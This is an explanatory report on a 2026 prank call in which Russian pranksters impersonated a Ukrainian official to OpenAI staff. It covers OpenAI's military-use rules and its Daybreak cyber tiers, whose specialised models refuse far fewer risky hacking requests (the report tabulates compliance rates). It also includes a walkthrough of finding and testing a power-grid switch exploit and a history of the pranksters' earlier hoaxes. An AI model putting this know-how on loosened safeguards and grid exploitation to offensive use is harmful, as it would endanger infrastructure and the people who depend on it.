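OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" for its work with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI does not allow the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

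The contract language that OpenAI quotes is weaker than the red line on weapons. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Read literally, this forbids only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by rewriting its own directive.

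The company also relies on running the models only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety checks, and not on devices in the field. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances follow the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so models supplied only through the cloud cannot power one. In an earlier memo quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), Sam Altman proposed allowing all uses except unlawful ones and those "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as autonomous offensive weapons.

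A staff officer can plan an attack with a model that runs in the cloud. The published contract language doesn't prohibit this if the attack is lawful, so the American agreement seems to allow offensive operations.

The March amendments added protections for Americans against surveillance. They also stated that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI treated these agencies as a separate case, so a request from the head of a foreign intelligence agency deserved at least as much care. The published terms do not give Ukraine any of the Pentagon's rights.

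### The general rules and their exceptions

OpenAI announced its current usage policies on 21 October 2026, but they did not take effect until 20 November, after the call. The October 2025 version therefore applied when the officials spoke to the supposed Umerov.

The two versions differ little on the points that concern Ukraine. The older text of the *Usage policies* already banned the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system" and required OpenAI's approval for national security or intelligence uses. In July 2026 the policies also banned the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The new version keeps these bans and adds law enforcement to the uses that need approval.

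The weapons clause, which ConductAtlas calls an absolute prohibition, is absolute only for ordinary users. The new policies let OpenAI grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, and the company gives national security as an example. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A government could therefore get permission for something that the policies otherwise forbid.

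OpenAI judges such requests by its national security principles. Its 8 July announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), applies them to existing work with the Pentagon as well as to new customers. The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, uses that evade the law or public oversight, or war crimes.

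OpenAI accepts offensive operations within those limits, reasoning that people may call the same operation offensive or defensive "depending on its purpose, context, and intended effects".

Crampton's reported remark about the unclear line between offence and defence is less surprising because it nearly paraphrases this sentence, which OpenAI had published months earlier. If he also said that his team's task was to explain the point, he may have meant explaining an existing policy to colleagues who disliked it, rather than lobbying for a new one.

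OpenAI also vets its partners. It gives priority to the United States and its allies and partners, but it also considers democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. In July it listed eight countries with which it had recently set up cyber partnerships, including Poland, Germany, Japan and Australia, but not yet Ukraine.

OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into something like case law. It plans to share these precedents within the company but has not promised to publish them, so outsiders may learn that the principles have changed without seeing the cases that led to the change.

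### How Daybreak access works

To protect against misuse in cyber work, OpenAI screens users' requests with filters outside the model and trains the model itself to refuse some of them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's 10 August announcement of the two tiers, explains how each changes these protections. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests.

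Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the tiers the same way. According to Axios, many defenders had complained that AI models refused legitimate requests. The launch came days after OpenAI delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

OpenAI compared the models on an internal set of advanced requests, such as ways to get past a login or gain higher privileges on a computer:

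| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the riskiest requests, and the move from Blue to Red that Crampton mentioned would be a large step. The figures measure how readily the models comply more than how skilled they are. In one OpenAI test, which asked models to turn a browser flaw into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised model within the standard number of turns.

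By the end of November the rules for newer models were more complicated. According to OpenAI's help page *OpenAI Daybreak - Trusted Access*, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its normal safeguards under Blue, and an organisation with Red still needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Red is open to approved businesses and other organisations, though a few individuals have it by exception. Governments apply through a separate form.

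Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they want to do to pass OpenAI's checks. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. Help Net Security reports that Daybreak's existing users include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies, so being military does not in itself rule out an applicant.

After approval, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects. Users must sign legal statements about their work, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since 1 September 2026, individual users have also needed a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Zier's suggestion of hardware keys for Ukraine was therefore close to standard practice, although the published requirement covers individual accounts and may not apply to a government's workspace.

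These controls are strongest while the work stays inside OpenAI's service. The company can see a user ask about a flaw, but it cannot track the answer once the user copies it into an email. In August it was still working on better monitoring, which it hoped to introduce within weeks.

### One flaw in power-grid software

Suppose an engineer at a Ukrainian power company asks a model to examine the software that opens and closes switches at substations. The model finds that the software accepts a certain command without checking who sent it. Another part of the system might block outsiders, so the engineer tries the command on a test copy that isn't connected to the grid. The switch in the copy opens. She now knows the flaw is real, and she has an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of it.

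She reports the flaw to the software's maker, which adds the missing check. She confirms that her exploit fails against the new version, and the company installs the fix.

An attacker would need the same knowledge up to the moment the switch opened in the test copy. He would then look for a power company that still used the faulty version, get into its network and send the command to real switches. Until then, the code and the requests to the model could be identical in both cases. The cases differ in who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed to the test, which the model cannot determine from the code.

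Even the fix can help an attacker, because a skilled person can often work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Other power companies, perhaps including some in Russia, may use the same software, and not all of them will update it at once. A government might also not tell the maker about the flaw and save it for an operation of its own, which would leave its own power companies exposed unless it found a quiet way to protect them.

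OpenAI has done this kind of work for defensive purposes. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. They checked the results and reported them to Google, which released a fix. Before they contacted Google, the findings would have been just as useful for attacking Chrome's users.

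OpenAI's categories overlap for the same reason. A mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists malware analysis under both "defensive operations" and "authorized offensive testing". "Offensive" there describes tests that the owner has permitted, not attacks on an enemy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a malware development operation in which many of the requests could have come from ordinary programmers. The company closed the accounts involved.

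The Daybreak terms deal with the problem by making permission the test, which gives a fairly clear answer for a state at war. Kyiv could order an attack on a Russian power company, and the order might be lawful, but the company would not have agreed to it, so the attack would still be unauthorised on the natural reading of the terms.

### Choosing targets for weapons

The purpose of a request is much clearer when a model helps choose a weapon's target. Someone who asks it to rank enemy positions for an artillery strike has revealed what the answer is for. The word "offensive" can still mislead, since an air-defence crew also chooses targets when it decides which incoming drone to shoot down. But a model that helps with either decision contributes to the use of force.

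OpenAI does not ban this work for approved governments. Its principles exclude systems that find, select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation. People do not have to approve each action, but they must decide beforehand what type of target the system may engage, where and for how long it may operate, and under what constraints. OpenAI promises to examine systems more carefully the closer they come to the decision to use force.

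A Ukrainian request for help with targeting would therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic refusal. The request would also need an exception to the weapons ban in the usage policies.

### The call compared with the rules

Most of what the officials reportedly discussed fits the published rules, or would fit them if OpenAI gave the necessary approval.

| Subject of the call | Published rule | Result |
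|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian teams using Daybreak Blue to find flaws and check fixes | Blue covers both tasks on systems the teams may test | Consistent |
| Daybreak Red for "aggressive" tests of Ukraine's own systems | Red covers such tests after separate approval | Consistent |
| Hardware keys for users | Individual accounts have needed them since 1 September | Consistent |
| Access for more state bodies | Users may not share access, so each body would need approval | Consistent, with approval |
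| The defence ministry's needs | The September agreement is for civilian infrastructure, but the principles allow military work | Undetermined |
| Offensive use | Daybreak forbids it, but the principles allow it within limits | Beyond Daybreak, otherwise undetermined |
| Pentagon talks about tools for Ukraine | The published documents do not cover such talks | Undetermined |

The entry on offensive use depends on what OpenAI would have supplied. If Crampton had offered Daybreak for attacks on Russian networks, he would have exceeded what the rules allow. A new agreement could have allowed other offensive work if it passed OpenAI's review and respected the limits on the use of force.

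None of the published remarks clearly broke a rule, and an official has to be able to discuss a request before the company can review it. Crampton could have told the caller that OpenAI had published principles and a review process for such requests, but in the published excerpts he mentions only his colleagues' reluctance.

### The argument over military supply

When Baker announced the Daybreak agreement, she said Ukraine was "already on the front line" and its defenders needed support now, Stan reports. Rafe Pilling, who studies cyber threats at the security company Sophos, welcomed the agreement. He called Ukraine's cyber defence team strong but overstretched and said any initiative to reinforce it was very timely, according to InternetUA's summary of a BBC report.

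Both were talking about defence, but OpenAI's principles go further. The company writes that democracies should not go without powerful AI while their adversaries use it with less regard for rights and law. It accepts that protecting people may involve force, and leaves the decision to use it to accountable governments that respect the rule of law. On this view, a company that refused all offensive work would be overruling an elected government on how to resist an invasion.

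Some critics doubt that outsiders could tell whether the limits were working. In March The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon contract, so the public had to trust Altman, Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. The objection would be stronger for a secret agreement with a country at war. OpenAI replies that its safety checks and staff with security clearances protect the red lines, and that it can end a contract if the customer breaks the terms.

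In August, OpenAI added a programme to help public oversight bodies understand and supervise government AI, which it announced in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). This could help officials who already have access to secret programmes, but it would not let the public read the contracts.

Anthropic's objection in its dispute with the Pentagon was narrower. According to Built In, the company wanted binding guarantees on two uses it considered unacceptable, but did not reject military work or every offensive operation. The government replied that private companies had no right to dictate how it conducted national security operations. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that it is "not elected" and that the hardest questions belong to the democratic process. But it keeps its own red lines, so it too believes that a supplier may refuse a lawful request.

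The companies have also differed on who should get powerful cyber tools. InternetUA reports that Anthropic tightly restricted access to its systems because it considered them too powerful, while OpenAI let some European companies and British banks use its most advanced cyber models. OpenAI's warning that attackers will soon catch up is a good argument for finding and fixing flaws quickly. It is a much weaker argument for offensive use, because attacking Russian networks would not fix the flaws in Ukrainian ones.

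The OpenAI leaders who Crampton said opposed offensive use have not publicly explained their reasons. They might share a concern stated in the company's principles, that powerful AI in the hands of any government can concentrate power and make that government's mistakes more harmful.

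## How the recording was published and how OpenAI responded

OpenAI was already investigating the call when Vovan and Lexus published their recording on 11 November 2026. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the inquiry had begun "weeks ago". The company does not appear to have mentioned the inquiry publicly before the recording came out, so the pranksters could choose when the story broke and which parts of the conversation people heard about first.

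### The order of events

The times below are Moscow time, which in November is eleven hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

- Probably between late September and late October: the three officials hold the call with the supposed Umerov.
- Some weeks before 11 November: OpenAI opens its inquiry.
- 11 November, 12:24: Life.ru publishes the earliest known report, and a second article at 12:28.
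- 11 November, 14:02: Vesti reports that the pranksters have put the recording on their Telegram channel.
- 12 November, 02:53 (still the afternoon of 11 November in San Francisco): The Intercept publishes Biddle's article, with OpenAI's statement and a link to a copy of the recording on Rumble, a video-sharing site.
- 12 and 13 November: Ukrainian outlets take up the story, and Wilkins criticises OpenAI's security.
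- 18 November, from 08:21: Russian outlets carry the pranksters' interview with RIA Novosti.

The time of the Telegram post is unknown, but Life.ru's first article refers to "published materials", so the pranksters had released all or part of the recording by 12:24. Life.ru's two articles came out less than four minutes apart and cover different parts of the conversation, so the outlet must have prepared both in advance.

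It is also unclear whether the Telegram or the Rumble copy came first. The Rumble upload apparently had an English title, "Prank with AI management", which suggests the pair also wanted an audience outside Russia.

Life.ru published its first report at 1:24 a.m. San Francisco time, about 14 and a half hours before Biddle's article. Neither Life.ru nor Vesti carried a comment from OpenAI, so for the rest of that day their readers had only the pranksters' version of the call. Biddle's article added OpenAI's confirmation that the prank had happened.

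### When OpenAI discovered the deception

OpenAI said it had doubted the call well before the recording appeared. No independent evidence supports this, and the company had a reason to say it, since discovering a deception looks better than learning of it from the Russian press. But Evans also said that OpenAI had worked with outside authorities, who would know if the inquiry had started only that morning. A false claim would have been risky, so OpenAI's account is probably true.

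Evans did not say when the company reached its conclusion. OpenAI most likely knew before 11 November that the caller was an impostor, since one answer from Umerov's real office would have been enough to establish it. Finding out who the caller was would have been harder. The company may have identified Vovan and Lexus during its inquiry, or it may have learned their names only when they published the recording.

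Nobody has explained what raised the first doubts. One of the officials might have written to Umerov's real office after the meeting and received a puzzled reply, or the go-between in San Francisco might have discovered his mistake.

If the inquiry was weeks old, the pranksters also held on to the recording for weeks. They have not explained the delay.

### OpenAI's statement

Evans's statement, as Biddle quotes it, is three sentences long and begins, "Weeks ago, we launched a thorough investigation into the call's authenticity." Evans confirmed that the call took place, but he did not give its date or explain why the company had become suspicious. An investigation into authenticity could establish that the caller was not Umerov without examining what the officials told him. OpenAI would normally want to know that too, but Evans did not mention it.

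He added that OpenAI had acted "internally and with the relevant authorities", but did not name the authorities. American law enforcement would be an obvious choice after a call from someone impersonating a foreign intelligence chief. OpenAI might also have told the Pentagon, which is a customer. Ukraine's government could have helped most, because it could find out directly whether Umerov had taken part. If OpenAI did contact Kyiv, Ukrainian officials knew about the prank weeks before the public did and had time to look for the go-between.

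OpenAI concluded that the call was "a prank" by people who had previously targeted officials and "other companies". Evans did not name Vovan and Lexus or mention Russia. The callers also use the word "prank", and it suits OpenAI because it sounds much less serious than an intelligence operation. But a recording made as a joke can be just as useful to a government as one made by its spies. The pair deny working for the Russian state, and Evans did not say whether the investigators had considered that they might be.

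OpenAI's response ended, "We took action to prevent similar situations from happening in the future." The Ukrainian news site Glavcom noted in *Росіяни видали себе за українських посадовців і обманули OpenAI* (2026) that the company had not disclosed any specific changes to its checks. The "action" could be anything from a new procedure for the whole company to a warning for three people. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description could help the next impostor, but OpenAI could still have said in general terms whether it had introduced a new rule and which staff had to follow it.

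The largest omission from Evans's quoted statement is what was said on the call. He neither defended nor disowned Crampton's remarks about offensive use. He also did not say whether the officials had revealed anything confidential, or comment on the company's contacts with the Pentagon about Ukraine. His silence does not confirm every report about the call. Companies often avoid commenting on leaked conversations in detail, because once they deny one passage, people assume the rest is accurate.

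Evans could have responded to the remarks on offensive use by pointing to OpenAI's July principles and saying that Crampton was discussing a known policy. This would have made the remarks look less like a secret, but it would also have drawn attention to a policy that many readers had probably never heard of. Two days later, Wilkins quoted the same statement and had no further comment from the company.

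### What each country's media put first

Vesti's headline on 11 November translates as "Pranksters Vovan and Lexus found out what help OpenAI is preparing for Ukraine". The article first reports that the company intends to expand its cooperation with Kyiv, then explains that the officials thought they were speaking to Umerov. It treats the prank as a way of obtaining information and gives little attention to how three experienced officials came to believe the caller.

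Life.ru, which receives financial support from Russia's digital ministry, also led with OpenAI's plans, but more cautiously. It called them "alleged" in its first headline and noted in the article that OpenAI had officially confirmed only the protection of civilian facilities. It illustrated both of its reports that day with pictures its editors had made using ChatGPT.

The Intercept led with the deception, under the headline "OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters Into Thinking They Were Speaking to Ukrainian Official". Crampton's remark about a deep relationship with Ukraine appeared directly below. In the first sentence, Biddle wrote that the pair had tricked the officials into "a candid conversation about arming Ukraine". American readers therefore learned of two embarrassments: the company's failure to recognise an impostor and its officials' willingness to discuss military work with him.

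Glavcom's headline translates as "Russians posed as Ukrainian officials and deceived OpenAI". The article's second sentence is about the Ukrainian official who helped them without knowing their real intentions. Glavcom presents Ukraine as a victim of the prank along with OpenAI. Another Ukrainian site, kv.com.ua, described the callers as "Russian agents" in its page title, but the article itself calls them pranksters and gives no evidence that they are agents.

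Glavcom's article is based on Biddle's, and it also helps with some uncertain points about the call:

- Baker and Zier both said that they had met the real Umerov before and were glad to speak to him again. Zier's remark about hearing his voice again therefore probably referred to the real man, and not to an earlier conversation with the impostor.
- It was Baker who said that OpenAI had been in contact with the Pentagon about possible help for Ukraine. Wilkins had reported such talks without naming the speaker.
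- Crampton said that offensive and defensive uses of AI can be hard to separate. This supports the more natural reading of the odd phrase "quite conditional" in Wilkins's quotation.

Two OpenAI officials who had met Umerov did not realise that the caller was someone else, so the company could not blame the mistake on staff who had never dealt with him.

The emphasis of Russian coverage changed on 18 November, when the pranksters explained how they had arranged the call. The state-owned news agency Prime headlined its report *Пранкеры рассказали, как украинский чиновник помог им организовать звонок OpenAI* ("Pranksters told how a Ukrainian official helped them organise the OpenAI call", 2026). Life.ru's headline that day was similar. "Helped" is accurate, but someone who read only the headlines could think that the official had knowingly taken part in the prank.

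The state broadcaster RT published a shorter version, *Вован и Лексус разыграли руководство OpenAI* (2026), and changed the meaning of one passage. In Vesti's longer quotation, the go-between lists frontier models and military AI as separate requests. RT combined them into "frontier AI for military use", which excludes other uses a government might have for the best general-purpose model, such as translating documents or protecting its computers.

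### The purpose the pranksters gave

According to Vesti, the pair told RIA Novosti that they were satisfied with the conversation, especially because they had exposed a dispute inside OpenAI over whether to give Ukraine military AI. They added that they hoped the company's "aggressive zeal" would now cool. The Russian verb, *поумерится*, contains most of Umerov's name, so they may have intended a pun, though the verb is also common in this expression.

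The pair's stated aim was political. They hoped publicity about the call would make OpenAI less willing to supply technology to a country at war with their own. But they stated this aim only after the prank had succeeded, when it was easy to claim a larger purpose, and the interview does not establish that they had it when they first contacted the go-between.

On 11 November, Vovan and Lexus had stressed OpenAI's plans for wider cooperation with Ukraine, but a week later they were most pleased to have revealed a disagreement inside the company. Both accounts could be true, since a company can expand a partnership while its leaders argue about how far to go. But if there was already strong resistance inside OpenAI, the company was less eager to arm Ukraine than "aggressive zeal" suggests.

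Both sides of that dispute could use the recording. Opponents of offensive work could cite the embarrassment as a reason to avoid the subject. Supporters could reply that the prank exposed a weakness in the company's identity checks and was irrelevant to whether Ukraine should receive the technology.

The pranksters also said Ukraine was using every possible means to get the most advanced American AI. The only evidence they offered in the interview was the go-between's efforts. They then mocked OpenAI, saying it had confirmed the prank and was investigating, but should first deal with its own leaders, who were responsible for national security and still fell for such tricks.

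The pranksters described the inquiry as still in progress, although Evans had spoken a week earlier of one that had already concluded. OpenAI may have been examining another question, such as what the officials had revealed. More likely, the pair repeated the news of the inquiry without paying attention to whether it had ended, as they had no obvious way of knowing what was happening inside the company.

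### Official reactions and consequences

The coverage of the prank contains no public response from the Ukrainian government, Umerov, the three OpenAI officials, the Pentagon or Congress. It also contains no mention of dismissals, lost contracts or changes to Ukraine's access to Daybreak.

Ukraine, the Pentagon and the three officials each had reasons to stay silent. Any comment from Ukraine would have invited questions about the go-between, whom the pranksters had not named. The Pentagon would have had to address its reported contacts with OpenAI over Ukraine. The three officials could hardly have discussed the call without also discussing company policy, which Evans had avoided doing.

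Vesti ended its 18 November report by reminding readers that Ukraine's military intelligence agency had added Vovan and Lexus to a database. Vesti did not say when this happened or connect it with the OpenAI call, so the listing is not evidence that Ukraine responded to the prank.

OpenAI's other defence work continued, including its part in the NATO exercise that month, and governments could still apply for Daybreak. If the company became less enthusiastic, these programmes did not show it. It could have become more cautious about offensive work for Ukraine without outsiders noticing, because it had never publicly offered any.

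## Vovan and Lexus's earlier calls to Western officials

Almost every part of the OpenAI call had a precedent. Vovan and Lexus had posed as Umerov in May 2026, when they called national security advisers to the presidents of Lithuania and Estonia. They had used intermediaries who acted in good faith since at least 2016. They had also held earlier recordings for weeks or months before publishing them, so the delay in publishing the OpenAI call was normal for them.

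### From Russian targets to foreign leaders

According to their interview in Meduza's *If you're sliding into totalitarianism, you might as well do it glamorously* (2016), Kuznetsov has a law degree and moved to Moscow in 2011 to work for a tabloid, while Stolyarov studied economics and then dealt with state contracts. They first pranked Russian pop stars and ordinary people. Kuznetsov became known for a call in which he posed as Arkady Dvorkovich, an aide to President Dmitry Medvedev, and told Vladimir Churov, the head of the election commission, that Medvedev was firing him. Most accounts date the call to late 2011, just after a disputed parliamentary election, though Meduza gives 2012.

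The pair turned to foreign politics in 2014, when they began working together and Russia annexed Crimea. They called Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, pretending to be the son of Ukraine's deposed president, Viktor Yanukovych. In another call, roughly a decade before they spoke to OpenAI, they posed as Ukraine's interior minister and got an American general, Kevin McNeely, to talk about US military aid to Ukraine.

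In March 2016, while the Ukrainian soldier Nadiya Savchenko was on hunger strike in a Russian jail, Vovan and Lexus forged a letter from President Petro Poroshenko's office asking her to stop. They found volunteers on Facebook to translate it into Ukrainian, then sent it to her lawyer, Mark Feygin. He took it to the jail, and she ended the strike. As the go-between in San Francisco later did, Feygin believed a falsehood and passed it on to someone who trusted him.

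Stolyarov told Meduza that the pair begin with "the smallest person" and work upwards, collecting a little information from each contact and drawing a diagram of who knows whom. They went through a chain of ten people to reach the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in February 2016. Stolyarov said some of their "agents" did not know they were helping. The pair's account of the OpenAI call closely matches this description, which makes it somewhat more believable, although both accounts come from them.

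Foreign officials then became their main targets. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists twenty successful hoax calls to national leaders and other senior figures since 2003 and attributes fourteen of them to Vovan and Lexus, one tentatively. The tentative case was a 2020 video meeting between the Danish parliament's foreign policy committee and someone posing as Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the Belarusian opposition leader. The Copenhagen Post's *Russian satire duo behind Danish foreign policy committee prank* (2020) reported that the pair had admitted to it. The impostor brought up animal brothels, but the conversation still lasted at least 40 minutes.

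Absurd remarks of this kind seldom end a call. In 2017, Rick Perry, then the American energy secretary, spent 22 minutes discussing the Paris climate agreement and pig manure as a source of power with a caller posing as Ukraine's prime minister, according to MPR News' *Rick Perry duped by Russian duo* (2017). By comparison, the caller posing as Umerov gave OpenAI's officials little reason for suspicion in the published excerpts, where he asked only questions that a real Ukrainian official might ask.

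### The main cases compared

| Date of call | False identity | Target | Route in | What the target disclosed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Denys Shmyhal, Ukraine's prime minister | Ben Wallace and Priti Patel, Britain's defence and home secretaries | For Wallace, an email from a supposed embassy aide | Wallace's replies about a supposed Ukrainian nuclear deterrent | Britain blamed the Russian state, and YouTube banned the pair |
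| January 2023 | Volodymyr Zelensky | Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve | Emails to his assistant that cited a call with the European Central Bank | His expectations for interest rates | Internal investigation that found no violations |
| September 2023 | A senior African Union official | Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister | Her diplomatic office | That European leaders were tired of the war in Ukraine | Her diplomatic adviser resigned |
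| 2024 | Petro Poroshenko, Ukraine's former president | David Cameron, Britain's foreign secretary | Text messages, then a video call | His views on Ukraine's prospects in NATO | The Foreign Office announced the hoax itself |
| May 2026 | Rustem Umerov | Deividas Matulionis, adviser to Lithuania's president | Telephone call | By his account, only Lithuania's official position | Checks with Kyiv and a public warning from Umerov |

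The email that led to the call with Wallace went first to another government department, which forwarded it to the Ministry of Defence, according to a news report that Walker quotes. Coming from colleagues probably made it look more respectable. Wallace disclosed the call on 17 March 2022, and Patel then wrote that she had received a call earlier that week. The pair also tried and failed to deceive the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, according to Firstpost's *UK ministers receive prank calls from Russia* (2022).

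The subject of the Wallace call was convenient for Moscow. The impostor posing as Shmyhal said that Ukraine wanted its own nuclear deterrent, an accusation the Russian government had already made. Even if the target reveals no secrets, a polite answer is enough to produce a clip in which a British minister appears to take the accusation seriously.

Meloni's remark was more damaging because she volunteered an opinion that European leaders avoided stating in public. The pair published it on 1 November 2023, about six weeks after the call. Resignations are unusual in these cases, but her diplomatic adviser, Francesco Talò, resigned within days.

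Cameron grew suspicious when the caller posing as Poroshenko asked him for other people's contact details, and he stopped replying. The Foreign Office announced the hoax on 7 June 2024, before the pranksters released their recording. OpenAI could have done the same during the weeks of its investigation but did not.

Involving a second government office did not necessarily prevent these calls. DW's *Russian pranksters posing as Ukraine's ex-leader call Merkel* reports that Germany's Foreign Ministry provided the translation when the pair, posing as Poroshenko, called the former German chancellor Angela Merkel. Merkel told the ministry afterwards about the "impression" the caller had made on her, but her office did not explain what it was.

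The calls had much worse consequences for two Russian writers, Boris Akunin and Dmitry Bykov, than for any Western politician. In December 2023 Vovan and Lexus published recordings in which the two men, thinking they were talking to Ukrainian officials, expressed support for Ukraine. Publishers and booksellers in Russia withdrew the writers' books, and Russian investigators opened a case against a company that kept selling Akunin's.

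### Jerome Powell and the Federal Reserve, January 2023

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has released the most detailed record of how the pair arrange a meeting. Jason Leopold, a Bloomberg investigative reporter, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 27 April 2023, the day he read about the prank. The Fed sent him a few pages and withheld more than a hundred because its inspector general was still investigating the call. Leopold applied again in February 2024 and received staff emails and the inspector general's report. He went through them in *How Russian Tricksters Duped the US Fed Chief* (2025), an episode of his podcast, Disclosure.

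The first email reached Powell's assistant just after 8 a.m. on 10 January 2023. The sender, who claimed to be Kyrylo Tymoshenko, the deputy head of Zelensky's office, wrote that Zelensky had just had a productive conversation with Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, and wanted to discuss the war's effect on the world economy with Powell. The assistant acknowledged the request four minutes later, and Powell agreed to a call within hours.

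The impostors used two email addresses, neither of them a Ukrainian government address. According to The Stack's *Federal Reserve passed Treasury Secretary's details to Russians after social engineering incident*, one used ukr.net, a popular Ukrainian email provider open to the public, and the other used a domain that combined Zelensky's name with the ending ".team". Either address could have exposed them, but nobody at the Fed noticed in two weeks of correspondence.

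The Fed's International Finance division contacted the Treasury Department, as staff were supposed to do when a foreign official got in touch, and nobody raised a concern. Investigators found that everyone "felt comfortable" because Lagarde had recently spoken to the same person, but Vovan and Lexus had deceived her too. The Fed's staff also relied on an exchange with the European Central Bank at the bottom of the email thread. OpenAI would later rely in a similar way on a Ukrainian official whom the pair had already fooled.

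None of these enquiries verified the sender's identity. According to the inspector general, "no single person or group was solely assigned" to verify foreigners who asked to speak to the Fed's leaders. The Fed had no procedure for checking with an embassy, the State Department or the White House, and its own security staff did not regularly vet such contacts. Powell told investigators that verification was International Finance's job. He added that he already knew nearly everyone he spoke to well, which may explain why nobody saw a need for a stricter procedure.

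Powell caught Covid and postponed the call from 19 to 24 January, when he joined by video from home. He noticed that the supposed Zelensky spoke better English than he had expected and seemed to be reading from a script, but he carried on for half an hour. When the caller asked for a machine to print money, Powell replied, "We have one of those, but we keep it in the basement." The caller also asked him to open a branch of the Fed in Ukraine, and Powell promised to get back to him.

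Powell's remarks about interest rates were more serious. He said that markets already expected two more quarter-point increases. After those, the Fed would consider whether to do more, and it would probably keep rates at that level "for quite some time". The Fed made the two increases on 1 February and 22 March. The video appeared on 26 April, too late for traders to profit from his remarks about them, but anyone who heard the conversation in January knew Powell's view eight days before the first decision.

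The pranksters then tried to reach Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, through Powell's office. On 27 January the false Tymoshenko asked for an introduction and said that going through the Fed would be "fast and confidential". The assistant sent Yellen's email address. Approaching Yellen was probably a mistake, because on 8 February someone at the Treasury called the Ukrainian embassy and learned that Zelensky had never requested a meeting.

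Two days later Powell's assistant asked Lagarde's office whether the original introduction was genuine. Lagarde's staff replied within fifteen minutes and advised extra caution. They believed that she had spoken to Zelensky on 6 January, but they had since learned that Tymoshenko had left his post on 23 January, the day before Powell's call, and they had heard again from somebody using his name. The Fed's board complained to the inspector general the same day, so staff realised what had happened 17 days after the call and more than ten weeks before the public did.

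The inspector general opened an investigation on 14 February, interviewed 11 employees, including Powell, and reported in November. He found "no violations of law, regulation, or policy". If there was no clear rule on identity checks, this finding does not show that staff checked identities adequately.

The investigators also considered whether Powell had disclosed confidential information. One person they interviewed thought his comments on interest rates at least looked confidential. Powell disagreed because investors already expected the increases, and the inspector general confirmed that they did. Powell also had the authority to change the classification of such information, so he could hardly have broken the rules by revealing it. Even so, an investor would have valued hearing the chair privately confirm the expected increases.

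A preliminary technical examination found no sign of hacking, though the Fed rebuilt Powell's computer as a precaution. As a "simple fix", Powell suggested that someone at the Fed call the relevant embassy when an unfamiliar official asks to speak to the chair. Leopold criticised the inspector general for making no recommendations of his own. The Stack quotes one mild suggestion that the Fed could develop a baseline of meetings with foreign officials to help with security monitoring.

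### Deividas Matulionis and the voice of Umerov, May 2026

Matulionis advises Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, on national security. He had met Umerov, so several outlets treated his case as evidence that a voice clone can deceive someone who knows the person being imitated. razomua.media called it the first publicly confirmed case of its kind, but Matulionis's own account supports a weaker conclusion.

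According to Kauno diena's *Prezidento patarėjas sako sulaukęs apsimetėlio skambučio, įtaria Kremliaus provokaciją* (2026), Matulionis told reporters on 1 July that the callers had "apparently" used artificial intelligence to imitate Umerov, and that he had been "almost" convinced he was speaking to him (translated from Lithuanian). The word "apparently" indicates that he was inferring the use of a voice clone, and he gave no technical evidence for it. He also had some reason to prefer this explanation, because it is less embarrassing to be fooled by advanced technology than by a good impression.

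According to Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026), the pranksters dubbed the English conversation into Russian, so outsiders cannot easily tell from the published recording whether they cloned Umerov's voice. A clone is plausible because his public speeches and interviews provide plenty of material to copy. But a skilled mimic with a convincing topic might have been enough, since a telephone line removes much of the detail in a voice and neither man was speaking his native language.

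The caller posing as Umerov proposed regular contact with the advisers of all three Baltic presidents, perhaps over Zoom. Matulionis said the Lithuanians then began checking the call. They first heard that the number was genuine, but a second check showed that only its last four digits matched Umerov's. They also consulted their Ukrainian counterparts. razomua.media's claim that Matulionis remained convinced for "nearly three months" cannot be right, because the call took place in May and was published on 1 July, at most two months later.

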